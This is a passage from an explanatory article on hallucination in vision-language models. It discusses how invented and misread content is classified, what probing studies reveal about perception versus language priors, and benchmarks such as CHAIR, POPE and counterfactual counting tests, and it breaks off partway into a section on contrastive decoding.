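where d is the share of pairs of judgements that disagree. A value of 0.41 thus means that about 30 per cent of pairs disagreed, and 0.57 means about 21 or 22 per cent.

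The researchers then compared the annotators' labels with those the writers had intended or Gemma 3 had predicted. Two kinds of mismatch stood out: annotators sometimes found no hallucination where one had been intended or predicted, and they confused invention with mischaracterization. This confusion was especially common in the preselected answers and in the human-written ones, whose writers had chosen the type of mistake in advance.

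The instructions may be part of the cause. Annotators are supposed to choose "invention" if the thing does not exist in the image, and one example is a "red bus" when no bus is visible. They are supposed to treat a taxi called a bus as a mischaracterization, but an annotator could apply either rule to that case, since no bus is visible there either. The instructions for actions overlap as well. "Imagined actions unsupported by the image" are inventions, but describing a standing dog as running is a mischaracterization.

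In one item from the French part of the dataset, for example, the question is what the black sheep is doing, and the model MiniCPM-V answers that it is grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators labelled the words "mouton noir" (black sheep) as an invention, presumably because they saw no black sheep in the picture. Gemma 3 had labelled the same answer a mischaracterization. The annotators disagreed about how much of the answer was wrong. One marked all of it, while another marked four separate phrases.

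Gemma 3 did not apply the labels very reliably overall. Mickus and colleagues counted its label as correct if at least one annotator had used it. By this lenient standard, it was right on 66 per cent of the human-written items and on 46 to 57 per cent of the answers from each of the five models. Automatic counts of inventions and misreadings may therefore be much less exact than they look.

### Pointing to the region

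A dog called a wolf can be described as one misread dog, or as an invented wolf and an omitted dog. Comparing names gives the second description, and the SHEEP rule about taxis gives the first. One can settle most such cases by asking whether anyone can point to the region of the input that the claim is about. Someone looking at the photograph can point to the dog that the model called a wolf, so the error is a misreading. The dog was not omitted, because the model reported the animal but got its species wrong. Nobody can point to anything in the kitchen photograph that the model called a fork, so the fork is invented.

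An error is a misreading only if some region of the input contains something that the model has described wrongly. If a model reports a dog lying on gravel that is in fact bare, one can point to the gravel, but nothing on it could be what the model called a dog, so the dog is invented. In a recording the region would be a stretch of sound, and in a document it would be a line or a word. The SHEEP instructions already treat text this way, classing STOP read as SHOP as an OCR problem and a sign that isn't in the picture as an invention.

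Suppose a photograph shows a shadow on a wall, and a model reports a person standing there. If the reported person is where the shadow is, the model has misread the shadow. If the model reports both the shadow and a person next to it, it has invented the person. An evaluator can handle such cases by pairing each thing in the answer with at most one thing in the image. A pair with a wrong description is a misreading. Anything in the answer without a partner is an invention, and anything in the image without a partner is an omission if the task called for it. The model's answer may also attribute the shadow to somebody outside the frame, which could be a good inference.

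A wrong number can be a misreading or an invention, depending on the model's output. Suppose a cartoon character has four fingers on one hand. If the output is "five", the model has misread the number of fingers, because one can point to the hand it miscounted. If the output adds that the fifth finger has a ring on it, the model has invented a finger, because there is no fifth finger to point to. The same distinction applies when a model describes a three-legged cat as having four legs. With a separate label for miscounting, as in SHEEP, annotators don't have to choose between the two, but the label doesn't show whether the model added something.

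Actions are harder to classify. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of models that describe video, uses "fabrication" for actions that a visible object suggests but that nobody performs. For example, a model might describe a person standing beside a bicycle as riding it. Under the region test this is a misreading, because the person and the bicycle are both there and the model is wrong about what the person is doing. It would be an invention if the model reported a cyclist passing through an empty street.

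The test will not settle every case. An answer such as "there is a wolf" doesn't give a location, and in a cluttered picture the evaluator may have to guess which part of it the model meant. Asking the model to draw a box around the wolf could help, but the model may also get the box wrong. Resemblance is also a matter of degree, and Esquirol's officer, who took stalks of straw for beaks, is a borderline case. An answer about an image that the model never received has no corresponding region, and it may belong to a further kind.

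### The kind of error and its cause

The region test shows what is wrong with an answer but not why the model made the error. *HallusionBench* (2023), by Guan, Liu and colleagues, is an early attempt to sort errors by cause. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which people edited by hand. The paper uses "language hallucination" for cases where the model relies on assumptions from its training and perceives something without relevant visual input. It uses "visual illusion" for cases where the model misinterprets accurate visual information, failing to recognise or understand what it was given.

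To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model each question twice. For some questions, they gave the model an original picture and then an edited one. For others, which it might be able to answer from memory, they gave it no picture and then a map, chart or table. If the model answered correctly at first but gave the same answer for the edited picture, where that answer was wrong, they called the error a language hallucination, because the model seemed to be answering from memory. If it answered incorrectly about the original picture, they usually called the error a visual illusion.

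In one case, the researchers swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map. GPT-4V had correctly answered without a map that Delaware was the farthest north, and it gave the same answer when shown the edited map. In another case, it compared the lengths of two lines correctly in the original picture but not in the edited one. Because its answers differed, the researchers recorded a visual illusion. They classed 22 per cent of all GPT-4V's failures as language hallucinations, 46 per cent as visual illusions and 32 per cent as mixed or uncertain.

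These percentages depend heavily on the sorting rules. Suppose an edit changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". A model that answers the original correctly and gives a definite wrong answer to the edited picture must have answered "yes" both times. This counts as a language hallucination, even if the model only failed to detect the edit. Errors caused by expectation can also be misclassified, because a wrong answer about an original picture counts as a visual illusion even though a strong expectation may have caused it.

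Rohrbach and colleagues looked for the cause more directly. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistake as a captioning program. One program captioned a picture of food "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", which suggests that the fork came from the preceding words. Across the programs they tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that matched the language model's predictions.

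The causes cut across the kinds of error:

| | The language prior outweighs the image | Perception fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | A program adds a fork to a plate of food with broccoli (Rohrbach and colleagues) | A model takes part of a toilet as evidence of a sink and reports a sink as well (*Two Causes, Not One*) |
| **Misreading** | GPT-4V puts Delaware farthest north on a map where it has changed places with Arizona (Guan and colleagues) | GPT-4V wrongly compares the lengths of two lines (Guan and colleagues) |

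The map example shows how confusing the terms can be. The error is an illusion by the psychiatric definitions, since the map was there and the model reported it wrongly, but Guan and colleagues call it a language hallucination because of its presumed cause.

The sink is an invention because the model also recognised the toilet when asked about it, so "sink" refers to nothing in the picture. Calling the toilet a sink would have been a misreading. The cause is less clear than its place in the table suggests. *Two Causes, Not One* attributes the error to a wrong match between visual features and a concept, but adds that such errors are especially common with objects that usually appear together. The model's learned association between bathrooms and sinks may therefore have contributed to the wrong match.

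*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) also finds mixed causes. It distinguishes failures to capture enough visual evidence from failures in the reasoning that follows. In a manual check of 200 hallucinations, about 16 per cent were attributed to perception, 20 per cent to reasoning and 10 per cent to both. More than half fit none of these groups.

Jin and colleagues also separate perception from reasoning, arguing that errors in the two need different remedies. A model that has failed to recognise an object may only need to examine the image again, whereas a mistake about a complex relation needs more elaborate checking. They trained a model to locate each error, name its type, explain it and suggest a correction. With this feedback, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 68.8 to 81.2 per cent. The type label was only one part of the feedback, so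 the whole gain can't be attributed to it. The model that supplied the labels also often got them wrong, scoring about 60 out of 100 for classification, or 52 when every type counted equally.

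## How models misread what is in the image

When a model reports a blue cup as green, the error may have arisen at any of several points. The software may have shrunk the photograph too far, the encoder or the projector may have lost the colour, or the language model may have received the colour and still produced "green". The answer is the same in every case, so researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors or alter its input to find the fault.

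### Resolution and patches

Many systems shrink a photograph before they cut it into patches. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested what this does with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each picture they computed

margin = score of the answer the image supports − score of the expected answer,

where the scores are the raw numbers, called logits, that the model converts into probabilities. If the margin falls by 1, the odds of "eagle" against "parrot" drop to about 37 per cent of what they were.

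Three of the eleven open models tested receive pictures only 224 or 336 pixels wide. Blurring the full-size pictures or adding noise to them barely affected these models' answers, because shrinking the pictures afterward removed most of the damage. When the researchers shrank the pictures before adding the blur or noise, the models gave the expected answer more often. Shrinking also removes fine detail from the originals, so a scratch a few pixels wide on the cup would never reach these models.

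Object size matters too. Shrinking the contradicting object to half its size lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08 on the four models tested, which cuts the odds of the right answer by a factor of two or three. Enlarging the object didn't help.

Resolution explains only some misreadings. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by giving a dog a clearly visible fifth leg. They prepared each picture at three sizes between 384 and 1,152 pixels, and size made little difference to how often models counted correctly.

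### The encoder and the projector

Engineers train encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP to match images with their captions. The caption "a dog in a garden" fits a five-legged dog as well as a four-legged one, so this training does little to make the encoder record the number of legs. The encoder is therefore a plausible cause when a model misreads such details.

Researchers check whether an encoder has lost a detail by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover it from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new images, the vectors contain the detail in some form. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with probes on the output of the encoder, the projector and the language model. Vo and colleagues did the same for leg counts in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model with a SigLIP encoder. They trained probes to tell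 four-legged mammals from five-legged ones and, separately, four rectangles from five, tasks on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Where the count is read | Legs, % correct | Rectangles, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| After the projector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The encoder preserved the number of legs, and the projector lost only four points. The large drop came between the last layer and the answer. The model answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals, although a simple classifier could still recover the right number from the model's vectors.

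Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The rectangle results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because pictures have no usual number of rectangles for the model to have memorised, yet it did only moderately better than chance on them. The probes also had an advantage because they trained on 5,598 pictures for this one question. An image generator had added the extra legs, so a probe might have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg.

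*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in six larger models, including Qwen3-VL. It used 83 cases where changing the image had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on each model's encoder distinguished the changed images from the originals 72 to 79 per cent of the time, but the models' answers changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. For changes that did affect Qwen3-VL's output, the probes succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time. The changes with almost no effect were therefore somewhat harder to detect in the encoder, but not nearly hard enough to explain why the answers so rarely changed.

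### Information that the language model holds but does not use

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors arise after the visual evidence has reached the language model. They asked two older open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the vectors for the part of the image showing the object contained the right answer.

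One method takes the language model's final step, which normally ranks candidates for the next token, and applies it to the image vectors at every layer. If this step ranks "yellow" above "red" and "blue" for the vectors of a yellow car, that counts as evidence that the vectors encode the color. A probe then combines the rankings from all the layers, and a second probe checks whether the vectors also encode the car.

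The right answer was present in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Because a probe can find evidence that isn't there, the researchers also worked out a minimum. They covered the objects with noise and counted how often the probe then found nothing. They assumed that the probe finds nothing at least this often when the evidence really is missing. It follows that

share of errors with missing evidence ≤ P(probe finds nothing in the original) / P(probe finds nothing in the noisy version).

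For LLaVA, the first probability is 15.6 per cent and the second works out at about 69 per cent. Evidence was therefore missing in at most 22.5 per cent of LLaVA's errors, which means it was present in at least 77.5 per cent. For Qwen, it was present in at least 61.0 per cent of errors.

Other researchers have traced where in the network the evidence starts to affect the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could read the right answer from the middle layers of three models, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. In the eleven models Vankadaru and DuTell studied, the evidence moves between 53 and 74 per cent of the way through the network, from the image's positions in the sequence to the position where the answer begins. A small set of attention heads, the units that compute the attention weights, writes it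 into the answer. The evidence takes the same route whether or not the image contradicts expectations.

If the evidence is present but unused, it should be possible to make the model use it. So far this has worked for only a minority of errors. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention to the object in question, which corrected 25 per cent of the errors where their probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of those where it hadn't. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the heads that carry the answer based on the image, which corrected between 12 and 33 per cent of the cases where the model had answered from expectation instead. Better methods may correct more, but some details that a probe can read may be stored in a form that the later layers can't use.

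### Reporting the usual form of a familiar thing

In many misreadings, the model identifies a familiar thing correctly but then reports how such things normally look. To test this, Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, and people discarded the unclear results. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted perfectly on a set of unaltered pictures, but they counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2.1 per cent of the time. In 94 per cent of their wrong answers, they gave the normal number. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, their accuracy averaged 17 per cent.

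The background contributes to the error. When the researchers removed it, average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent. Training also matters. Moondream-2B, a very small model whose developers had trained it to count, got 74 per cent of the leg questions right.

Suppose someone shows a model two pictures of the same dog, one normal and one with a fifth leg, and asks about each, "How many legs does this animal have?"

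| Answer for the normal dog | Answer for the five-legged dog | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | The answer follows the picture |
| 4 | 4 | The model recalled the usual number, or failed to detect the extra leg |
| 4 | 6 | The extra leg affected the answer, but the model miscounted |
| 5 | 5 | The answer doesn't follow the picture, perhaps because the prompt warned of altered images |

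The normal picture alone can't distinguish the first three rows. A model that never counted anything would get full marks on a benchmark of ordinary photographs. The second row is still ambiguous with both pictures, but a third picture, of an invented five-legged creature with no usual number of legs, helps to settle it. If the model counts the creature's legs correctly, recall is the better explanation for its answer about the dog. If it fails there too, it probably can't count legs.

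In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran the two-picture test on 16 models with 554 pairs. On average, the models were right on 91.6 per cent of the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent of the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1 per cent of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4 per cent. People scored 98.9 per cent on the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones, compared with 64.6 per cent for the open model Gemma-4-31B.

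Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models recall the usual number rather than count, because errors from poor counting would be spread over many numbers instead of falling mostly on the usual one. But a model that failed to detect the change in the image would also give the usual number. Their other experiments give better evidence for recall. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture itself must prompt the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the subject harder to recognise and raised accuracy by 4.3 points, even though it removed information.

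The gain is small, however, and so are the others. Warning the models that some images were altered added 4.3 points. Most tests ran without step-by-step reasoning, and turning it on for four models added 3.8 points. Increasing attention to the counted parts added 3.3 points, even with the best of twelve settings chosen for each open model. The models remained more than 40 points behind people.

Altering a picture can lower or raise a model's accuracy. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on counting questions fell from 93.2 per cent on original pictures to 15.1 per cent on altered ones, and nearly all the errors matched what would normally be expected. On industrial pictures, its accuracy rose from 72.6 per cent on the originals to 85.1 per cent on the altered versions.

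### Altered illusions

Optical illusions also test recall, because their correct answers are well known. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. A model that answers "they are the same size" may have compared the circles, or it may have recognised the illusion and recalled the answer.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities with fake illusions, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. They asked how the circles appear and how they actually are. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 genuine illusions, a higher rate than that of typical human answers. For the fake versions of those 21, it got both right only three times. In 17 cases it was right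 about the appearance but wrong about the actual sizes. People's most common answers were right for all the fake illusions.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built the larger test, VI-Probe, from 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation. They made 870 original pictures and altered each at ten strengths so that the answer remembered from the classic illusion became wrong. They also made a control version of every picture without the parts that cause the illusion, leaving, for example, just the two circles. A model scored only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"

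The controls are the best feature of the design, because they measure how well a model can detect the same change when there is no famous illusion to recognise. Sun and colleagues summarise the comparison as

R = |drop in accuracy from original to altered illusions| / |drop from original to altered controls|.

For GPT-5 this is 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the fifteen models.

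| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48 per cent on the illusions, but for different reasons. GPT-5 nearly always gave the remembered answer, whereas Haiku did about equally well whether that answer was right or wrong. GPT-5 also missed almost half of the altered controls, so it probably failed on some illusions because it didn't detect the difference. A low R is harder to interpret, because Haiku and the small Qwen model both have one even though Haiku detected many of the changes and the Qwen model detected very few.

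Sun and colleagues also told the models to disregard what they knew and "base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2 to 66 per cent on altered size illusions but fell from 98 to 14 per cent on the originals. The researchers interpret this as a switch from recalling to looking, which they say shows that GPT-5 could see the differences all along. The results don't establish this, because the average of the two scores fell from 50 to 40 per cent, which means the instruction did not make GPT-5 better at telling equal figures from unequal ones. GPT-5 may instead have taken "visual perception" to mean how the figures appear. The well-known answer is that they look different, which happens to be correct for the altered versions.

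The Müller-Lyer illusion has two lines of equal length, with arrowheads pointing inwards on one and outwards on the other. In a further experiment, the researchers deleted the lines and left only the arrowheads. GPT-5 still answered every time that the two lines were equal. By the region test, this is no longer a misreading, because the image has no lines to point to.

### Newer models

BlindTest, a set of simple geometric tasks, became a popular demonstration in 2024 of how poorly these models see. Vo and colleagues give the score at the time as 58 per cent. Some abilities of this kind have since improved a great deal. On chessboards that Vo and colleagues altered, GPT-4.1 counted the pieces correctly 9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 85 per cent of the time. However, GPT-5 still counted animals' legs correctly only 5 per cent of the time.

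Strong models still fail harder tests of plain perception. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 questions across 17 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 answered nine correctly and Claude Fable 5 three, while people averaged 96 per cent. Without the images, GPT-5.5 got two right. With only five questions per task, the scores for single tasks mean little, but the overall gap is very large. Answering from memory can't explain much of it, since an unfamiliar picture has no usual number of regions to remember.

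Vankadaru and DuTell ran part of their experiment, which tests conflicts between image and expectation, on three models from late 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. As with the open models, degrading the picture made the expected answer more likely. When the researchers cropped the picture to the contradicting object, the three models answered according to the image in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 51 per cent for a random crop of the same size. These models therefore usually report the unexpected object when it is large and clear. In the eleven open models, a clearer picture and a weaker expectation each made the right answer more likely, but together they explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation between cases, which is too little to predict which images a model will misread.

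## How models add things that are not in the image

The objects that models invent are seldom random. A model is much more likely to add a fork than a surfboard to its description of the photograph of the kitchen table, and invented surfboards appear in descriptions of beaches. A model may add an object because it usually accompanies the real ones, because the model has run out of things to report in a long description, or because the question implied that the object was there. Training on captions that mention things the model could not see also teaches it to guess. Speech recognisers make a similar error when they write words for silent stretches of a recording, and models sometimes describe pictures they never received, but most of the research concerns objects added to a real photograph.

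### Counting the objects in a caption

The CHAIR score of Rohrbach and colleagues has two versions. The kitchen description's score of 25 per cent was CHAIR per instance, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The other version counts captions:

CHAIR per sentence = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a model captions four photographs and mentions 3, 4, 2 and 7 objects, or 16 in total. The second caption includes one object that is not in the image, and the fourth includes two. CHAIR per instance is 3/16, or about 19 per cent, and CHAIR per sentence is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Long captions raise the per-sentence figure because each further object may be invented. If each mentioned object had an independent 5 per cent chance of being invented, 14 per cent of captions with three objects would contain at least one invented object, compared with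 40 per cent of captions with ten.

A model can therefore lower its score by writing less. Suppose a second model names only the two most obvious objects in each photograph. Its eight mentions are all correct, so both its scores are zero. But if annotators had listed 20 objects in the four photographs, the first model would have reported 13 of them and the second only 8. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall, the same measure as AMBER's Cover score, alongside CHAIR for this reason.

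Models can invent more objects when they write longer captions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested five early models with two prompts. InstructBLIP did best, with invented objects in under 4 per cent of its captions, but those captions averaged only eight or nine words. Asked for "a short caption", LLaVA wrote 64 words on average, and 33 per cent of its captions contained an invented object. Asked for "a brief description", it wrote 91 words on average, and the share rose to 63 per cent. The sha​re of its object mentions that were invented also rose, from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent, so the extra mentions were less reliable than the earlier ones.

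CHAIR also counts only objects on a fixed list. Rohrbach and colleagues used the 80 object types that annotators had labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They added a table of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person", and a rule that keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. To determine which objects were in each image, they combined the labels with captions that people had written, because either source alone missed objects and made correct captions look wrong. Plates are not on the list, so a model could invent one in every caption without affecting its score.

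### Asking about absent objects

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler test, POPE, that avoids captions altogether. The tester asks whether a named object is in the image, and the model answers yes or no. The standard version has 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each. Three are about objects in the image and three are about absent ones, which the tester chooses in one of three ways:

- At random. For the kitchen table this might be a zebra.
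- By frequency. The tester takes the commonest objects in the whole collection that are missing from this image.
- By co-occurrence, which Li and colleagues call the adversarial setting. The tester takes the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the image, such as the fork.

The main score, F1, combines two others:

precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / questions whose right answer is "yes"

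F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers yes gets three of every six questions right, so its accuracy and precision are 50 per cent. Its recall is 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67 per cent. A model that answers at random has an F1 of about 50 per cent, and one that always answers no scores zero because it never correctly answers yes. An F1 of 67 per cent may therefore mean that a model did not use the image. In Li and colleagues' tests, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in two of the three settings and scored exactly 66.67. LLaVA answered yes at least 95 per cent of the time and scored between 67 and 69.

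Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIR score ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA is a poor choice for this comparison because it answers yes to nearly everything, which produces an F1 of about 67 however the question is worded.

The comparison of answers with captions is more convincing. When asked, MiniGPT-4 denied the presence of 1,445 objects, and only five of those appeared in its captions. The match was looser for objects that it mentioned in captions. It confirmed 961 of 1,034 and denied the rest, about 7 per cent.

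### Objects that usually occur together

POPE's three settings test the effect of co-occurrence, because the questions about present objects are the same in each and only the absent objects change. The accuracy and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that InstructBLIP wrongly answered yes for 16 per cent of the absent objects chosen at random, 31 per cent of the common ones and 45 per cent of those that usually accompany something in the image.

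The pattern holds for later models. According to the scores in *RePOPE*, by Neuhaus and Hein (2025), InternVL2.5-26B answered yes for 4 per cent of random objects labelled absent, 15 per cent of common ones and 24 per cent of co-occurring ones. MSCOCO's annotators had missed some objects that were in the pictures, more often co-occurring ones. Wrong and doubtful labels could account for at most about half of the increase from 4 to 24 per cent.

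When a model writes a caption, the words it has already written can suggest an object that isn't in the image. When it answers a POPE question, it has written nothing yet, so the suggestion must come from an association between what it detects in the image and the object in the question. Rohrbach and colleagues found signs of both in older captioning programs. Nearly all the programs they tested invented dining tables more often than any other object. These tables often followed the words "sitting" or "top", and invented sinks often followed "kitchen". The programs also tended to invent laptops in pictures with cats and chairs in pictures with dogs. There were exceptions, such as a bed in a bathroom.

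Li and colleagues examined the objects that four models' captions mentioned but the images did not contain. About half of these hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO. In images that contained a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. If the hallucinated objects had been spread evenly across the dataset's 80 object types, any ten types would have accounted for one in eight.

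Rohrbach and colleagues also changed the associations available to the programs by dividing the collection so that no pair of objects in the test captions had appeared together in the training captions. With this division, a program called TopDown invented objects in 11.3 per cent of its captions, up from 8.4 per cent with the ordinary division, and a simpler program's rate rose from 15.4 to 21.3 per cent. Another program did slightly better on the new division, but its object detector had already been exposed to the test images.

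An often-cited result from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhou, Cui and colleagues gave each caption a co-occurrence score and found higher scores for captions with invented objects than for captions without them. But the score is a sum over the invented objects in the caption, so the formula, taken literally, gives every caption without any a score of zero. The difference between the groups then follows from the definition.

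### Longer descriptions

Zhou and colleagues also recorded where invented objects appear in a description. They divided the position of each object's word by the length of the text, so an object named in the 90th word of 100 scores 0.9. Invented objects clustered toward the end. The models had also given the invented words lower probabilities than the correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a model starts close to the image but, after making a mistake, bases its next words partly on that mistake. An earlier experiment by Rohrbach and colleagues supports at least part of this. They ran TopDown twice on the same pictures, once normally and once while preventing it from naming any object that was absent from the picture. The two captions were identical until the first invented object. After that, 47 per cent of the words differed, and sometimes one invention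 led to another, as when TopDown invented a cat and then a chair.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation: the model runs out of things to report. Two sentences might be enough to describe a kitchen table fully. But the model has learned that detailed descriptions are longer and keep adding new content, so when a user asks for one, it goes on to describe things that kitchens usually contain.

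They tested this on 500 images with three older models, including LLaVA-1.5. In one experiment they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the models to describe other details. In another they cropped the image to its central third, which left fewer objects to describe. Invented details appeared earlier in the answer after both changes, and adding more description to the prompt made them appear earlier still. Accumulated error can't easily explain this, because the added sentences described real objects and the models had not yet made a mistake.

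A weakness of the experiment is that it measures the relative position of inventions, not their number. Inventions would also come earlier on average if the model wrote a longer answer after the same first mistake. Cropping also cuts objects in half, which makes them harder to recognise. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has run out of real objects to describe may invent a chair and then describe the cushion on it.

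Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five different prompts for the same image. About 30 per cent of the inventions appeared under only one prompt. The rest recurred, which suggests that particular images lead models to particular inventions. Asking a model again and keeping only what it repeats would not remove these recurring inventions.

### Questions that presuppose an object

If a picture contains no magazine, a model can correctly answer no to "Is there a magazine in the picture?" But answering either yes or no to "Is the magazine to the left of the cup?" implies that there is one, so the model has to say that there is no magazine. Such questions can also mislead people. In 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that people were more likely to report having seen a non-existent object if she had earlier asked them about it.

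In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the presupposition from that of a confusing picture. For each of 258 MSCOCO images, they chose a clearly visible object and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They asked four questions about each image. The averages below are for ten models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

| What the question is about | Example | Correct, % |
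|---|---|---|
| The visible object | Is there a newspaper? | 97 |
| The absent look-alike, asked directly | Is there a magazine? | 76 |
| An unrelated absent object, presupposed | Which side is the television on? | 72 |
| The absent look-alike, presupposed | Which side is the magazine on? | 45 |

The models correctly denied that there was a magazine about three times in four, but when a question assumed there was one, they rejected the assumption less than half the time. Many of them must therefore have told the user where the magazine was even though they could tell it was absent. Qwen3.5-Plus rejected 75 per cent of the questions that assumed a look-alike was present, while the small Gemma-3-4B rejected 2 per cent.

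Reasoning made this worse. For the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, the average score rose slightly with reasoning on direct questions about look-alikes, from 79 to 81 per cent, but fell from 61 to 40 per cent on questions that presupposed them. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 75 to 37 per cent on the presupposing questions. The researchers suggest that the model carries the false premise through its reasoning and builds up weak visual cues into support for it.

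Many of these errors, however, are not inventions by the region test. If the model says that the magazine is on the left, and a newspaper is there, one can point to what it described. It has mistaken the newspaper for a magazine. It may also have correctly understood that the user meant the newspaper, because people often use slightly wrong words for things. The television is a better test of invention, and the models accepted that false premise 28 per cent of the time. The benchmark has no direct question about the television for comparison. Results from POPE's random setting suggest that the models would usually have answered one correctly, but POPE used different images and models.

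Other tests make a model more likely to report an absent object by deleting the object from a photograph and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged, as *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes. A place setting without its fork would still lead a person to expect one, but nothing in it looks much like a fork, so a model that reports one has clearly invented it.

### Captions that mention more than the model can see

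People who write captions see the full photograph. A model may receive a smaller copy, and its encoder may lose some of what the copy shows. If the caption mentions a fork half hidden under a napkin, and the encoder's vectors don't represent the fork, training still rewards the model for producing "fork". The model can only do so by guessing from the rest of the scene.

*HallE-Control* (2023) proposes that models learn to invent objects from training captions that mention things the image encoder cannot detect. The researchers found that models invented more objects when trained on more instruction data, and fewer when the encoder received larger images. They also found training captions that mentioned objects the encoder might have missed. These results fit the explanation but do not establish it. Extra data can change a model in other ways, such as by teaching it to write longer answers,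 and larger images would also reduce inventions if the encoder were mistaking small things for other things.

The source of the training text may also matter. Li and colleagues point out that the models that invented the most were trained mostly on examples written by text-only language models. These examples are long and detailed, and can include things that are not in the picture. InstructBLIP's developers mainly used public datasets with short answers. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differed in many other ways.

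Rohrbach and colleagues trained the same captioning programs either to predict the words of human captions or to maximise CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches the human ones. Training one program, TopDown, for CIDEr raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions that mentioned something not in the image rose from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. CIDEr penalises such inventions only weakly. For one picture with no bench in it, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87, while a caption that left out the bench scored 0.54.

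### Subtracting the expected words

If expectation is what puts the fork in the description, then removing the expectation should remove the fork. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to do this without retraining the model. They ran it twice at each step, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The second run is supposed to show what the model would write from expectation alone. They then combined the raw scores, or logits, for each candidate word:

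new score = (1 + α) × score with real image − α × score with noisy image

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and Leng and colleagues used 1. Suppose the model has written "a plate, a knife and a", and the only candidates are "fork" and "cup". The scores are made up:

| Candidate | Real image | Noisy image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
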